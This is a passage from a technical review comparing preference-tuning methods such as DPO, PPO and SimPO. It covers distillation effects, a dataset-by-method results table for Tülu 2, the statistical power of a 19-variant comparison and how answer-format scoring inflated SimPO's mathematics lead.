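A poor result can also come from the starting model. Distillation trains a small model on text from a larger one, and rare kinds of answer can disappear. Cha and Cho found that preference tuning worked less well on a distilled 135-million-parameter model than on the 360-million-parameter model it came from. Tuning the larger model before distilling it gave a better small model, with both DPO and PPO. A failure on the distilled model would therefore not have shown that either method, or its data, was bad.

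### Keeping the data and changing the method

Ivison and colleagues also trained Tülu 2 with both DPO and PPO on five datasets. They cut four of the datasets to 60,908 pairs each, while the fifth, from Chatbot Arena, had 20,465. In the table, each row is a dataset and each column is a method.

| Preference data | Average score with DPO | Average score with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
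| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO did better on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average and never by more than 1.2. The choice of data changed scores by 6.3 points with either method. Within PPO's average lead, it was 2.9 points better in coding and 2.5 points worse in truthfulness, so which method is better depends on the use. The comparison does not completely separate method from data, because PPO trains on answers that the policy generates during the run.

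More recent comparisons give little reason to expect a large gain from replacing DPO's loss with another. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), IPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing Amazon reviews, and some did noticeably worse. This preliminary test covered two tasks and scored outputs by how closely their wording matched real reviews.

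Li compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.27 points for each, an observed difference has to exceed about 6 points to pass the corrected test. The test can reliably detect only true differences of about 8 points or more, although Li claims it could detect a difference of 1 point. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, but the difference was not significant.

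SimPO's poor result is hard to interpret because Li did not tune the variants. SimPO ran with a beta of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, so the chosen answer's average log-probability per token had to exceed the rejected answer's by 5 to reach the target. A typical token in the chosen answer would then be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. That gap is extremely large, so the poor result may come from the configuration rather than the method.

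With the same beta and target, SimPO came first among the methods tested on the 7-billion-parameter model. It solved 85.8 per cent of the mathematics problems, against 76.4 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Much of that lead came from the format of the answers, because Li's main test accepted an answer only in the required format. A more flexible test of the same models, which looked for the answer anywhere in the text, lowered SimPO's score to about 80.9 per cent and raised that of supervised fine-tuning to about 80.3 per cent, reducing the gap from 9.4 points to 0.6.
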